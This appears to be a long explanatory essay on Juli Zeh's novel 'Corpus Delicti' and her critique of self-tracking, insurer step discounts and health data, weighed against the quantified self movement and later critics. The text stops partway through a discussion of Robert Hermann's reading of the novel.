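# Juli Zeh on self-optimization, self-tracking and health data

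## Juli Zeh, "Corpus Delicti" and the quantified self movement

Juli Zeh is a German novelist and lawyer, and a prominent critic of self-optimization, the continuous effort to bring one's body and performance closer to a measurable ideal. In her 2009 novel *Corpus Delicti*, she imagines a state that makes health a civic duty and monitors every citizen's body. Later, in interviews and in essays such as "Der vermessene Mann", she turned to self-tracking, in which people voluntarily record data about their own bodies or habits, such as steps, sleep, pulse or weight, usually with an app or a wearable device.

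Zeh, born in Bonn in 1974, studied law in Passau and Leipzig and took a doctorate in European and international law. Her first novel, *Adler und Engel* (2001), sold around the world, and her *Über Menschen* was the best-selling fiction hardcover of 2021 in Germany. She also lodged a constitutional complaint against the biometric passport, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected it. In 2009 she and the novelist Ilija Trojanow published *Angriff auf die Freiheit* ("Attack on Freedom"), a polemic against the surveillance state and against indifference to what happens to personal data. In December 2018 the state parliament of Brandenburg elected her an honorary judge of its constitutional court. Landtag Brandenburg's announcement, *Sechs neue Gesichter* (2018), lists her as Dr. Julia Barbara Finck and gives the term as ten years from 2019. FAZ's *Wieso Juli Zeh laut Bericht als Verfassungsrichterin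 aufhört* relays a newspaper report that she is now leaving the post early and regrets the decision. Her latest novel is *Pony Show*, a murder mystery from the publishing trade, which Sadeghi (2026) reviewed in October in *Neuer Roman „Pony Show“ von Juli Zeh*.

### From festival commission to school text

*Corpus Delicti* began as a play. In 2006 the Ruhrtriennale, an arts festival in the Ruhr region, asked Zeh for a text, and she hesitated because she had never written for the stage. Zeh (2020) describes the play's origins in *Fragen zu „Corpus Delicti“*, an invented interview based on the kind of questions readers and pupils had been sending her for a decade. The festival's motto for 2007 was "Middle Ages", but she had little interest in historical material, so she decided to write about a modern witch hunt, in which the state comes to treat a young woman as its enemy. She wrote the first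 draft in Rome in about six weeks, and the whole work took a little over a year. The title refers both to a court case and to the body, because the subject, as she puts it, was health mania, biopolitics (government that works by managing the bodies of a population) and the optimization of the body.

The play opened on 15 September 2007 at the Zeche Carl in Essen. The audience liked it, and backstage the festival's artistic director congratulated the company on a successful evening despite a practically unperformable text. Zeh went home wanting to put the script in a drawer, but about twenty theatres had staged the play by 2019. She turned it into a novel because a book could also reach people who were not in the right town on the right night.

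The novel appeared in 2009, and the English translation, *The Method*, followed in 2012. Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg, the state's education portal, lists the novel as an examination subject that teachers have had to cover since the 2021/22 school year, and several other German states have put it on their syllabuses. In October 2025 the publisher btb reissued Zeh's *Corpus Delicti* (2025) as a "modern classic". A film starring Hannah Herzsprung as the heroine and Damian Hardung as her brother was released on 1 October 2026, as announced in *»Corpus Delicti« von Juli Zeh im Kino* (Tischer, 2026).

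### Life under the METHOD

*Corpus Delicti* (Zeh, 2010) is set in Germany in the middle of the twenty-first century, and at first sight the country has done well. The opening pages describe wooded hills, flooded gravel pits, disused motorways and a vast expanse of solar roofs. Nothing stinks any more, and the common cold died out in the 2020s. The system of government, the METHOD, justifies itself by keeping everyone healthy.

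Every citizen in *Corpus Delicti* has a chip in the upper arm that stores bodily readings and passes them to the authorities. Uta Wagenmann's *Rezension* (Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, April 2009) highlights the supervised exercise machine in each home and notes that doctors, and through them the state, can call up a person's data at any time. Citizens must also file sleep and nutrition reports, take their own blood pressure and test their own urine. A central agency arranges partnerships, and officials analyse household waste water for harmful residues. Tobacco and alcohol are illegal, and in the novel's first hearing a judge issues a written warning to a young man whose blood has exceeded the caffeine limit once.

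In a *Wächterhaus*, or guardian house, reliable residents may take over the building's hygiene. They measure the air, check rubbish and sewage, and disinfect the stairwell. In return they get a plaque at the door and a discount on electricity and water, and nobody needs a face mask indoors. This is the closest thing in the book to a present-day bonus scheme, since the state offers a reward and the neighbours do the monitoring.

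The heroine, Mia Holl, lives in such a house. She is a biologist in her thirties with a spotless record, and she stops complying because she is grieving for her brother Moritz, who killed himself in prison after a murder conviction. Peschel (2018), in *Juli Zeh*, lists the signs: the exercise machine stands still, the blood-sampling kit and urine beakers lie unused, and dirty dishes pile up on the desk. When her case first reaches the court, the file contains only missing reports and home tests, and a sudden drop in her athletic performance. The judge stifles a yawn and proposes a talk and an offer of help instead of a warning.

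The conflict then escalates, as Mia wants to be left alone and the system makes no provision for that. By the end she is convicted of activities hostile to the METHOD, preparing a terrorist war and, among lesser counts, wilfully refusing compulsory examinations. Zeh prints this verdict before the first chapter, so the reader already knows the outcome when the friendly judge and the missing sleep report appear. Mia is sentenced to be frozen indefinitely. As Held points out in *Corpus Delicti*, a guide for teachers in Baden-Württemberg, the authorities revoke the sentence at the last moment to avoid creating a martyr.

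Koellner's *Data, love, and bodies* describes how Mia changes from a supporter of the health dictatorship to a member of the resistance. She first supports the METHOD because it saved Moritz when he had leukaemia as a boy, by searching huge databases for a match and compelling the donor to give bone marrow. Moritz drew the opposite lesson from nearly dying, and wanted to smoke, wade in the river, see many women and answer to nobody. The transplant later destroys him. It left him with the donor's blood and therefore the donor's DNA, so the genetic test on which his conviction rests points to the wrong man. Mia, a scientist, cannot ignore this error, which the state cannot admit because it claims to be infallible.

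Zeh gives the METHOD an able spokesman in Heinrich Kramer, its chief ideologue, a polished journalist and talk-show guest. He shares his name with the Dominican who published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, the witch-hunters' manual, in 1486. Mia's name recalls Maria Holl, an innkeeper in Nördlingen who withstood 62 sessions of torture without confessing and went free in 1594. The novel opens with the foreword to Kramer's treatise on health as the principle of state legitimacy, now in its twenty-fifth edition. He begins with a definition few people would dispute, health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which is almost word for word the World Health Organization's. He then adds that people must maintain and increase their health every day, into extreme old age, and that health is peak performance and a visible sign of willpower. Within a page he concludes that a person who does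 not strive for health is already ill. Kramer has turned what the World Health Organization calls a right, the highest attainable standard of health, into an obligation. The steps between his definition and his conclusion read much like a description of self-optimization.

Kramer's political argument, which Zeh restates in a passage of the interview book that Held reprints, is harder to dismiss. He argues that a state needs a justification that holds for everyone. People's minds, wishes and sufferings differ, but where their bodies are concerned, they all prefer health to illness and would rather not be in pain. A government that pursues health therefore acts on an interest that everybody shares. The weak point is how much a shared interest can justify. Moritz also prefers health to illness, but he does not put it above everything else, and nothing in Kramer's premise obliges him to.

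Zeh does not make all of the METHOD's interventions absurd. Just before Mia's file comes up, the court deals with a father who has skipped his baby daughter's compulsory screenings. The official who forced his way into the flat found the child starving and lying in her own excrement. Most readers will side with the official, which partly explains why there is no uprising in the book. Zeh says that the citizens want things this way, and that they mistake freedom from responsibility for freedom and live as if in a gigantic wellness hotel.

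### How Zeh says the book should be read

Zeh is wary of explaining her own novels. She says she mostly writes without a plan and often has little idea what is in her texts until editors and readers tell her. In her view, no reading, including the author's, ranks above the others. She tells pupils it would be unfair to set one of her answers against a teacher's interpretation.

She partly withdraws this for *Corpus Delicti*, which she calls her first and perhaps only political novel. In *Deutungen zum Roman „Corpus Delicti“*, a classroom selection from the interview book, Zeh (2024) defines political literature as containing a clear political statement that the author intended and the reader can recognise. Her other novels contain no such statement that anyone could extract. In *Corpus Delicti*, everything that happens serves her intention, which weakens the book somewhat as literature. She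 concedes that the construction is simple and the characters are prototypes for ways of thinking. The book rests on the conviction that a person's identity, freedom and happiness depend on the mind and not on the body. When her imaginary interviewer calls the novel a pamphlet against health policy, she replies that this goes a little too far.

Zeh does not claim to have predicted health apps, though the publisher's blurb calls the book visionary and readers commonly credit it with having foreseen them. In *Selbstzeugnisse zur Gattungsfrage bei „Corpus Delicti“*, she answers no when asked whether society will end up in a health dictatorship. She says dystopias are not forecasts but exaggerate present developments so that people can see them, and a future setting merely gives the writer more room to do this. She does not regard the novel as science fiction, and she deliberately left the technology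 vague. In her view, the devices that do appear, including sensors for vital signs, implanted chips and DNA analysis, were already part of life. She wrote that in 2020, but the hardware was not pure invention when the novel appeared in 2009. American regulators had cleared an implantable chip for patients in 2004, though it carried only an identification number.

As a prediction, the book has large gaps. In Zeh's 2050s, two big newspapers and television dominate public opinion, social media are never mentioned, and no company sells people the means to monitor themselves. Zeh says she would never have written the novel without the politics of security that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and health in the book is more or less a synonym for safety. She was not thinking of fitness trackers, so the case for the book's relevance to them has to rest on a similarity in attitude.

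In her subtitle for the interview book, however, Zeh asks when the term "health dictatorship" will turn from polemic into a description of the state of things. The word "when" implies that it will, which fits poorly with her flat denial that society is heading toward such a dictatorship.

### The quantified self

In 2007, the year *Corpus Delicti* premiered in Essen, Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly, two editors of the American technology magazine *Wired*, started a website called Quantified Self. Its motto was "self-knowledge through numbers". The name soon stood for a movement, and people now also use it loosely for self-tracking in general. The first meeting took place in 2008 at Kelly's house near San Francisco. Members told the others what they had measured, how they had done it and what they had learned, and groups in other cities copied this format.

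In "The Data-Driven Life", a 2010 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, Wolf described people who variously recorded their sleep, exercise, food, mood, sex, alertness and working time, many of them with home-made tools. One man weaned himself off coffee over four months by making each week's cup slightly smaller, then found from his log of concentrated work that he got more done without it. In *Corpus Delicti*, a young man appears before the judge because of caffeine. The self-tracker, by contrast, had chosen to investigate his own habit and was free to start drinking coffee again.

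This early self-tracking took effort, which limited it to enthusiasts. Fitbit, an American company, began selling a small clip-on step counter in 2009, the year the novel came out, and Apple's watch followed in 2015. A current smartwatch records pulse and sleep automatically, and many models also estimate blood oxygen or take a simple electrocardiogram. The wearer no longer needs to start with a question. The device collects data anyway, and the app supplies targets, often a number of steps or hours of sleep that its makers have set in advance.

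In Germany, self-tracking has long since spread beyond hobbyists. Held introduces the novel to teachers by observing that fitness, tracking and health apps are part of everyday life, as are employers and insurers who reward healthy living, and that these turn millions of people into "transparent citizens".

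## Zeh's case: how voluntary self-tracking becomes control

Zeh's main text on self-tracking is the essay "Der vermessene Mann", which was in print by 2014. The title is a play on words, since *vermessen* means both "measured" and "presumptuous". Baumann (2014), in *Tagebuch in Zahlen*, a guest article for the Swiss magazine *Netzwoche*, quotes the essay's boldest sentence and paraphrases the reasoning around it, and the steps below that come from the essay follow Baumann's rendering. The link between illness and failure comes from Zeh's interview book of 2020. Together the two texts give this argument:

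1. Self-tracking assumes that there is an optimal way to live and that it leads to an optimal body ("Der vermessene Mann", by 2014).
2. Where there is an optimum, there are measurable deviations from it (the same essay).
3. Reward and punishment can attach to those deviations (the same essay).
4. Illness then counts as a form of personal failure (*Fragen zu „Corpus Delicti“*, 2020).
5. An overstretched health system gains by making self-tracking a general duty, because insurers can then refuse benefits under the *Selber-schuld-Prinzip*, the own-fault principle, to people whose illness they blame on how they lived ("Der vermessene Mann").

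Some of these steps are much better supported than others. The claim that self-trackers believe in an optimum is a sweeping observation about them. Wolf's coffee drinker wanted to get more work done and had no ideal body in mind. Baumann offers a better defence of the claim. People learn very little from a reading on its own, so they compare it with a normal weight, the food pyramid of the Swiss nutrition society or the figures other users post online. The comparison introduces an optimum, even for a user who never chose one.

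If there is an optimum, it follows that people can deviate from it, provided the device measures what the optimum is about. A wristband counts steps, but the optimum is supposed to be health. Rewards and punishments can also be attached to a number, but only if somebody wants to pay for the steps.

The move from deviation to blame is less secure. If the right lifestyle guarantees the right body, then anyone with the wrong body must have had the wrong lifestyle. Baumann also concludes that whoever falls ill has not taken enough care. The inference is valid, but it depends on the word "guarantees". If exercise only lowers the odds of a heart attack, some people who exercise will still have one, and nobody can infer from their illness how they lived. Moritz, in the novel, had leukaemia as a boy. Zeh does not endorse the inference but fears that other people will make it. In a passage quoted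 by Juster (2023) in *Juli Zehs Corpus Delicti*, she writes that a society that treats illness as failure is well on the way to becoming inhumane and losing its solidarity.

The last step is a forecast, although Zeh put it in the present tense and wrote that the health system was already looking forward to the general duty. It combines two predictions, universal tracking and refused claims, and the first could come true without the second. Zeh did not invent the own-fault principle. Juster points to a 2007 initiative by the health minister Ulla Schmidt which, in Juster's summary, allowed higher contributions or reduced benefits for people who fell ill through their own fault. An insurer would once have struggled to show how a customer had lived, but self-tracking supplies evidence because a wristband keeps a daily log.

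### Two colleagues and a step discount

By January 2015, the first half of Zeh's argument had a commercial counterpart. The insurance group Generali had announced vouchers, gifts or discounts for customers who collected their own health data and sent it in through an app, according to a parliamentary question from the Left party printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Datensammlungen über Versicherte in der privaten Krankenversicherung* (2015).

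An invented example shows how the stages Zeh describes would apply to such an offer. Suppose a hundred people each pay an insurer 400 euros a month, and the insurer takes 20 euros off for anyone whose phone reports an average of 8,000 steps a day. Katrin accepts. The 8,000 steps are the optimum, the app shows how far she is above or below it, and the 20 euros are the reward. She already walks to work, so she gains 20 euros and loses nothing that she can see. In a week with flu, her average drops to 3,000, and she catches herself walking round the block with a fever.

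Her colleague Jonas declines. He may well walk more than she does, but the insurer has no record of it. If the walking doesn't reduce treatment costs and the insurer wants to keep its monthly income at 40,000 euros, it has to raise the basic premium to cover the discounts. With 60 people in the scheme, the discounts cost 1,200 euros, so the basic premium rises to 412 euros. Jonas pays that in full, while Katrin pays 392. With 90 people in the scheme, the basic premium is 418 euros. Katrin then pays 398, only 2 euros less than the original 400, and Jonas pays 18 euros more than the original because he doesn't share his step count. If the walking did cut treatment costs by as much as the discounts, his premium would stay at 400, and he would be worse off only compared with her.

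He faces group pressure as well as financial pressure. Baumann describes employers who give their staff step counters to use voluntarily, and wonders who will hold back once most of a team has joined in. Zeh's argument doesn't depend on this point, but the point strengthens it, because colleagues can see who has refused even when the employer never asks.

Then Jonas has a heart attack. People who remember that he turned the scheme down explain it by his refusal, and this is the move from deviation to blame. Under the own-fault principle, the insurer would also ask for his step record before paying for rehabilitation. Jonas, unlike Katrin, has no record to show, and people easily mistake a missing record for a bad one. (Mia's troubles in *Corpus Delicti* also begin with reports she has failed to send.) Ordinary commercial motives are enough to explain the story up to the surcharge. An insurer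 that demanded the record would need a different contract or a different law, and for that part Zeh offers only a prediction.

### Why a discount can do the work of a law

In the novel, a judge warns citizens whose readings are outside the norm. The discount also attaches a cost to conduct, but the customer chooses to buy the device, wear it and send in the results. If Katrin dislikes the arrangement, she has no official to resent, because she signed up for it herself. Zeh had already tried out a mild version of this arrangement in the novel's guardian houses.

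Zeh explains her choice of biopolitics as a main theme of the book by pointing to the market as much as to the state. In the interview book, she says that people's social success increasingly depends on how fit and healthy their bodies are, and so does the size of their insurance premiums. She also thinks that an age that supposedly worships individual freedom is in fact ruled by "control" and "conformity", and that most people may not be aware of it. An offer that a person may refuse fits this diagnosis well, because it appeals to her freedom to choose while paying her to choose what everyone else chooses.

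In Zeh's view, people stop noticing the control because they already share the thinking behind the offer. Juster quotes her as saying that most of us find it completely normal to view human life in terms of cost, efficiency and optimization: "Everything is measurable, everything can be improved." Someone who thinks this way sees a sleep score as information and does not ask who decided how sleep should be scored.

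Juster connects Zeh's remarks on data collection with nudging, which means steering behaviour through small changes to people's surroundings that require little conscious thought. A preset target would count, as would a device that buzzes on the wrist after an hour of sitting. The discount is a poor example because customers notice it and calculate what it is worth to them. But it gets them to wear the device, and the reminders can then work without anyone thinking about money.

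Resignation may play a part as well. In *Volkszählung „Zensus 2011“*, an interview with the law journal *Humboldt Forum Recht*, Zeh (2011) explained why so few Germans had objected to that year's census. She said politicians had persuaded them that practical constraints, "Europe" or "the economy" dictated everything, so they had become resigned and protested only when somebody wanted to rebuild a station or put up a wind turbine outside their own front door. She was talking about a compulsory survey, so applying her explanation to wristbands is something of a stretch. Her account of habit describes a mood and fits much everyday experience, but it does not show how many wearers have stopped noticing and how many have weighed the matter up and decided that they do not mind.

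### Freedom, the mind and the body

Zeh bases this argument, like *Corpus Delicti*, on the conviction that a person's freedom lies in the mind, not the body. In the interview book, she applies this conviction to democracy. She argues that mental maturity, rather than physical fitness, makes a person *mündig*, a German word for someone who can judge and decide independently and is therefore fit to take part in public life.

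This gives her a reason to reject the equation of illness with failure. If a citizen's standing rests on judgement, a weak heart does not lower it, and an insurer who ranks customers by pulse and weight measures nothing that bears on their worth. Zeh also wants government to address people's minds before their bodies. She told *Humboldt Forum Recht* that democratic politics has to balance interests and is not a dead machine where one throws in numbers at the top and the best solution drops out at the bottom. For instance, everybody knew that Germany was short of childcare, and politicians had all the data they needed but lacked the will to act.

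Zeh's premise that the mind carries freedom seems at first to conflict with her alarm about body data, since counting somebody's steps should leave that freedom untouched. Part of the answer is in a 2012 interview with the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, which Juster quotes. Zeh said she regarded everything to do with the body, health or birth as extremely intimate, a personal area in which "only I want to be the boss". The decisions are about the body, but the mind is supposed to make them. A user who goes for a walk because the app suggested it has handed the app a small decision, and Baumann makes the same complaint about devices that tell their owners what is good for them and when.

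Zeh separates mind and body too sharply. Pain, exhaustion and dementia weaken a person's ability to make decisions, which she values, so a policy that prevents them also protects that ability. She leaves a little room for this by saying that politics should address the mind "in the first place", which does not exclude the body. Her premise can therefore only count against policies that treat a healthy body as the measure of a person, not against health policy in general.

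### What she took from Foucault and Agamben

While writing the novel, Zeh read the French philosopher Michel Foucault and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben on biopolitics. Foucault starts from a change in power, from sovereigns who could put people to death and otherwise let them live to modern governments that try to improve life, lengthen it and make it more productive. In Juster's summary, institutions first disciplined individual bodies by watching and training them, and towards the end of the eighteenth century governments went on to manage whole populations. Across a population, illness constantly takes away strength and working time, and care costs money.

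Both stages have a counterpart in the step discount. The daily target trains Katrin's body, while pooling premiums makes her and Jonas part of a population whose costs someone has to keep down. Foucault's account also explains why Zeh expected an overstretched health system in particular to want everyone's data. Managers who worry about a health system's total costs have a motive to care how each member lives, even if they wish no one harm.

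Foucault also asked how a power devoted to improving life could end in mass killing, and Zeh takes up the question in the interview book. She argues that optimization presupposes a distinction between good and bad. Some lives then count as better and others as worse, "worthy" and "unworthy" in the language of the Nazis, and somebody higher up decides which are which. In her view, anyone who wants to optimize life must therefore also devalue some lives. A sick, disabled or merely very unfit life becomes a sad malfunction, to be improved if possible and otherwise shut out.

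The comparison is a harsh one to apply to a fitness band. A woman can want to run ten kilometres in under an hour without thinking less of anyone slower. But the remark about somebody higher up makes the passage more than a provocation, because an authority that defines the ideal and attaches benefits to it does rank people, whatever its intentions. Read this way, the argument applies fully to the METHOD, to an insurer in proportion to its power over the customer, and barely at all to a hobbyist who keeps a spreadsheet.

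Agamben's central figure is the *homo sacer*, a person stripped of all rights, whom anyone may kill with impunity but nobody may sacrifice. He argues that such people appear when a government declares a state of exception and suspends the law. Zeh uses the idea almost literally. Kramer tells Mia that the laws of the state of exception apply to enemies of the METHOD, and near the end she cuts the chip out of her arm and hands it to him as his rightful property. Carla Gottwein thinks Mia's status allows the METHOD to expel her from the legal order but not to torture her, whereas Juster thinks it permits torture too.

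Little of this carries over to self-tracking, because an insurer who withholds a discount doesn't change the customer's rights. Agamben's other worry, that private life and politics will merge, is more useful. When Mia tells the judge that she thought her grief was a private matter, the judge is astonished and asks what she means. An employee who has to give a reason for leaving a step counter in its box is in a milder version of the same position.

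### What Zeh proposes

The 2011 interview contains her most detailed proposals, but also a passage that is hard to reconcile with the essay. Asked about people who publish their data freely online, she called for a strict distinction between data that citizens give up voluntarily and data they are forced to give up. Only force, she said, seriously interfered with their rights. She considered voluntary disclosure a matter for consumer protection, like ingredient lists on food packets or rules against unfair small print. Beyond that, one had to trust people to look after themselves. She thought strict, state-mandated data protection on the internet was neither desirable nor practicable.

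By that standard, Katrin needs only a fair contract. "Der vermessene Mann" treats the same voluntary record as a possible basis for a future duty. Zeh may have changed her mind, but the interview already suggests how to connect the two positions. She justifies consumer protection by the unequal power of corporations and their customers, which is Jonas's difficulty. She also warns that stored data do not disappear when some ruler gets stupid ideas, citing the Nazis and East Germany. So a record given freely can serve a compulsory purpose ten years later.

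Her rules for compulsory collection are much stricter. They rest on informational self-determination, the right to decide who may collect and use one's personal data, which the Federal Constitutional Court established in its 1983 judgment on an earlier census. Zeh wants the state to collect only the data it needs and to justify every question by a purpose. She had asked several experts why planners needed to know about citizens' migration background, or whether their lavatory was indoors, and found none of the answers convincing. She thinks officials should work with code numbers when they do not need to know who somebody is. Above all, she objects to linking separate collections. She says that anyone who can combine the population register with the files of a person's health insurer and tax office knows practically everything about that person.

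These rules were meant for a state, but they would also limit an insurer's step discount. The insurer can check whether Katrin reached her target without knowing where or when she walked, let alone her pulse, and it should not pass the figures to another branch of the company. Zeh admits that such restraint is inconvenient, but she thinks responsible politics sometimes means not doing something useful because it would injure people's dignity.

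She has also gone to court over the biometric passport, with an unsuccessful complaint that Möbius (2016), in *Textanalyse und Interpretation zu Juli Zeh*, dates to 2008. Yet she does not want to rely mainly on judges. In 2011 she said it pained her that the Constitutional Court had to keep curbing the zeal of politicians who could have restrained themselves.

Her hope that people will come to see their data as property is the weakest of the proposals. She argues that nobody gives their belongings away to strangers, and that citizens will stop giving away their data online once they understand that it is worth money. That would help against companies that take data for nothing, but it does not help Jonas, because people may sell what they own, and a step discount is a sale at an agreed price. As such sales come to seem more natural, he looks odder for refusing.

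Education fits better with her premise that freedom depends on the mind. If it does, people need every chance to develop their judgement and personality, and a better-informed customer is more likely to ask what an insurer wants with the data. Zeh thinks novels can contribute to this education. Readers have told her that *Corpus Delicti* first made them see what could be wrong with a smoking ban, or how close prevention is to paternalism.

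Zeh does not want politicians to give up on improving people's lives. In the interview book, she observes that disaster comes from good intentions as well as bad ones, and that corporations such as Google are now turning their ideas for a better world into technology and money with almost no legal constraints. But a government that never regulated anything would let the strongest prevail. She calls it dangerous for politics to try to make things better, reprehensible to try to make them worse and pointless to try to keep them as they are. A ban on step discounts would itself mean politicians deciding what is good for people, and none of her remedies goes that far.

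## The case for self-tracking and the objections to Zeh

### Wolf and the claim to one's own data

Quantified Self co-founder Gary Wolf's description of self-tracking contradicts the first step of Zeh's argument, the belief in an optimal way to live. In "The Data-Driven Life" he called it "not really a tool of optimization but of discovery". He argued that people misjudge and forget things, and rely on guesswork because they don't notice much of their own behaviour. With numbers they can recover the trivial things they do all day, and he thought this everyday self was the one worth getting to know.

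His meetings followed the same idea, and speakers did not have to say whether they had reached a target. Wolf (2011), in *The Quantified Self and the Future of Health Care*, told medical professionals that speakers tried to answer three questions: what they were doing, why they were doing it and what they had learned.

Wolf also made a political claim. At a meeting in San Francisco, openDemocracy reported, he said the issue was "OUR data" rather than small or big data. The article took him to mean that people should be able to collect, interpret, use and even sell the records of their own lives. *You Own Your Health Data*, a post on the Quantified Self website, extends the claim to records that other people make. According to the post, a clinic only "borrows" a patient's results and the patient should have full access to them, though not every provider makes this easy or cheap. Someone who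 logs their blood sugar after meals can find out which breakfast suits them without waiting for the next appointment. Quantified Self's *Access Matters* goes further, expressing the hope that self-trackers will bring their own questions and practical knowledge to medical research, and even lead some of it.

Zeh largely agrees with Wolf on ownership, since she too wants people to regard their data as property. Her wish to be the boss in everything that concerns her body even supports the patient with the blood-sugar log. But her argument also allows the reply that an insurer can still ask people to hand over data they own, unless they never recorded it. Ownership gives the patient a right to refuse, but Zeh worries about the consequences of refusing.

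Wolf's distinction between discovery and optimization is also less clear than it sounds. Hille (2016), in *Kybernetische Biopolitik*, argues that self-tracking produces knowledge in order to regulate the person it describes. One of her examples is Sleep as Android, an app that runs on a phone placed on the mattress. It treats frequent movement as poor sleep and sounds the alarm during light sleep so that the user can start the day productively. The user discovers something about their sleep, but for a purpose the developer has already chosen.

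### What trackers do with their numbers

For her dissertation, *Balancing Care and Control* (2021), the cultural researcher Agnieszka Krzeminska studied self-trackers in Germany and California between 2015 and 2019. She conducted 22 interviews, speaking to some people more than once, and had about 30 informal conversations. The study focused on eight self-trackers, two from the Quantified Self movement and six ordinary users, and she met four of them again about two years later. She also tracked her own running, sleep, mood and productivity, and kept a diary of about a hundred pages on the experience.

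Krzeminska's participants had started tracking themselves because they had received a diagnosis, disliked a habit or something about their bodies, wanted to manage their training, or were curious. To her surprise, they seldom if ever spoke of self-optimization. They said they wanted "transparency" or to become aware of something. She concludes that they were trying to keep their lives in balance and that this effort involved both control and care.

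There was some experimenting of the kind Wolf had in mind. One participant asked whether something that might be true of most people was true in his or her own case, instead of accepting the average as a target. Others used the data as a diary or as proof of what they had achieved. But another asked, "Am I somehow not ok?", and Krzeminska also describes compulsive use and people who left decisions to the device. Some people with chronic complaints looked to the technology for a kind of salvation. This complicates the picture of the patient who no longer depends on a doctor, because that patient may come to depend on an app.

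Some people stopped tracking themselves. Krzeminska joined the Quantified Self group in Hamburg, whose meetings drew 20 to 30 people, most of them men. She eventually ran it alone because the previous organizer had lost interest in the group and in self-tracking. He was still trying to improve himself, but had moved on to a vegan ketogenic diet.

The study weakens Zeh's general claim about what self-trackers believe, but it can't show how common each attitude is. Krzeminska found her participants largely through Quantified Self meetings and a digital conference, and she belonged to the scene herself. People can also pursue an optimum without using the word. One participant called the body "a machine", and another asked how one could work any better. King and colleagues (2014), whose psychodynamic case study of a single self-tracker Krzeminska summarizes, come closer to Zeh's view. They concluded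 that fast-moving, growth-oriented societies treat constant self-improvement as necessary just to keep up.

Zeh could accept most of this. The later stages of her argument depend on what an insurer or employer does with a record, and a step count is equally useful to them whether a person kept it out of curiosity or ambition. But she would have to give up the suggestion that people who track themselves have already adopted the thinking of the METHOD.

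### Woopen on the value of large datasets

In the interview *It Is Good to Have a Lot of Data*, Grote asked Christiane Woopen how far society was from the health dictatorship in Zeh's novel *Corpus Delicti*. Woopen, a professor of medical ethics in Cologne, chaired the German Ethics Council at the time. She did not think such a scenario was imminent, though she said things were certainly heading that way in terms of what was technically possible. She thought it better to intervene too early than too late.

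She reasoned that insurers' bonus programmes at the time offered rewards without punishing anyone, and that too many people still wanted to keep control of their data for such programmes to become the norm. She saw nothing wrong with self-tracking itself, since some people find figures and charts reassuring while others rely on their own perceptions.

However, Woopen expected that in the long run one person's benefit would become another's disadvantage, and she named three groups likely to lose out. Some people can't meet the standard because of illness or their circumstances. Others have a different idea of health, like Moritz in the novel. Still others accept the standard and could meet it but don't want to share their data, like Jonas in the step discount example. She said that a health insurance system founded on solidarity should not disadvantage any of them. That condition is demanding,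 because a discount already disadvantages customers who can't or won't earn it.

Woopen argued for large datasets on medical grounds. Doctors who share records don't have to repeat each other's tests. If they can also compare a patient's data with the scientific literature, they can find the right drug and dose sooner, and combined data may reveal a risk of illness early enough to prevent it. Her conditions were that the use of data must respect privacy and self-determination and that the software must improve. An accuracy of 80 per cent is too low for many medical purposes, and she considered apps that assess skin changes much too imprecise. She also warned that nearly all wearables fell short of data protection standards and that careless users could end up as "puppets of the advertising industry".

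Zeh had in a sense already replied to Woopen, who quoted her remark that totalitarian structures now appear "in the guise of service offers". They disagree mainly about how much data anyone should collect. Woopen called the European principle of data minimization outdated. She thought that treating a patient as a whole person required bringing data together, and that severe penalties for theft and misuse mattered more than collecting less. Zeh objects above all to linking separate data collections.

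Woopen's argument is stronger where a doctor combines records to treat a patient who has agreed to it. Zeh's warning that stored data outlast governments is harder to answer with penalties, because a later government could legalize the misuse they are meant to deter. Woopen's optimism has a similar limit, since she trusted people to become critical and react in the end only as long as they did everything in their power to uphold the democratic order.

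### "Health dictatorship" and the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic gave Zeh's polemical term a use she had not planned when she wrote the novel. In *Corpus Delicti ou les Peurs de l’Homme Moderne*, Juster (2021) asks whether the book had predicted the crisis, using the French government's response as her example. She argues that fear of illness and death leads people to accept limits on their freedom of movement, assembly and education. The METHOD similarly promises citizens a life without that fear in return for their individual rights. Juster adds that people often fear remote or invisible dangers more than everyday ones such as slipping in the shower.

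The objection to this reading is that it makes ordinary public health look like tyranny. Rules against infection protect other people. A person who goes to a crowded party with a contagious disease may harm strangers who never agreed to the risk, whereas the young man in the novel who exceeds the caffeine limit endangers at most himself. In Juster's account, the METHOD blurs this difference by arguing that everyone's health is a collective matter because the sick would infect the healthy. That argument applies to a virus but not to a missed training session or a poor night's sleep. The pandemic rules were also temporary, and German courts overturned some of them, whereas the METHOD claims to be infallible and its exercise quota is permanent.

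Some pandemic rules may still have been disproportionate. But a critic of school closures has to ask how much infection the closures prevented and how much they harmed children, and the word "dictatorship" doesn't help answer either question.

Zeh's interview book appeared in May 2020, during the first months of the pandemic. In it, she flatly denies that a health dictatorship is coming. She also says that many modern dystopias show that total safety requires giving up all freedom and so defeats its own purpose. She wanted the world of the METHOD to look like a utopia at first and to reveal its totalitarian core only gradually. Zeh is warning against the pursuit of safety without limits, and a government that closes restaurants for two months to keep hospitals working is not doing that.

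Her argument also allows the reply that emergencies can change habits. Juster cites a 2009 article in *Die Zeit* for Zeh's idea that globalization and new technology make people uneasy and that society responds with still more technology and control. The contact-tracing apps of 2020 are a good test. Krzeminska counts them among the ways people now measure themselves, and health authorities recommended them to protect others as well as the user. The German app was voluntary, recorded encounters without names or locations, and kept those records on the phone. It came close to the rules Zeh had proposed for official data in 2011, so national health tracking doesn't have to resemble the METHOD.

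### Hermann's objection to the rule of the mind

The literary scholar Robert Hermann criticizes Zeh's conviction that freedom lies in the mind. His chapter "Wider die Herrschaft des Geistes" ("Against the Rule of the Mind") appeared in *Öffnung*, a collection edited by Meinen and Lehnert (2021). Hermann deliberately sets aside Zeh's essays and interviews and reads only the novel, against the background of a long Western tradition that ranks mind above body. He traces this tradition from Christianity through Descartes, who found certainty in thinking and distrusted the senses. The name METHOD may allude to Descartes' method of doubt.

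Hermann argues that the METHOD subjects the body to an idea, although it appears to put the body first. Mia comes to see this too when she says that her society has both sanctified the body and enslaved it. She realizes that she has treated her own body as a machine that has to run smoothly. So far, Hermann's reading supports Zeh, because a self-tracker who forces a tired body to meet a target is also subjecting the body to an idea.

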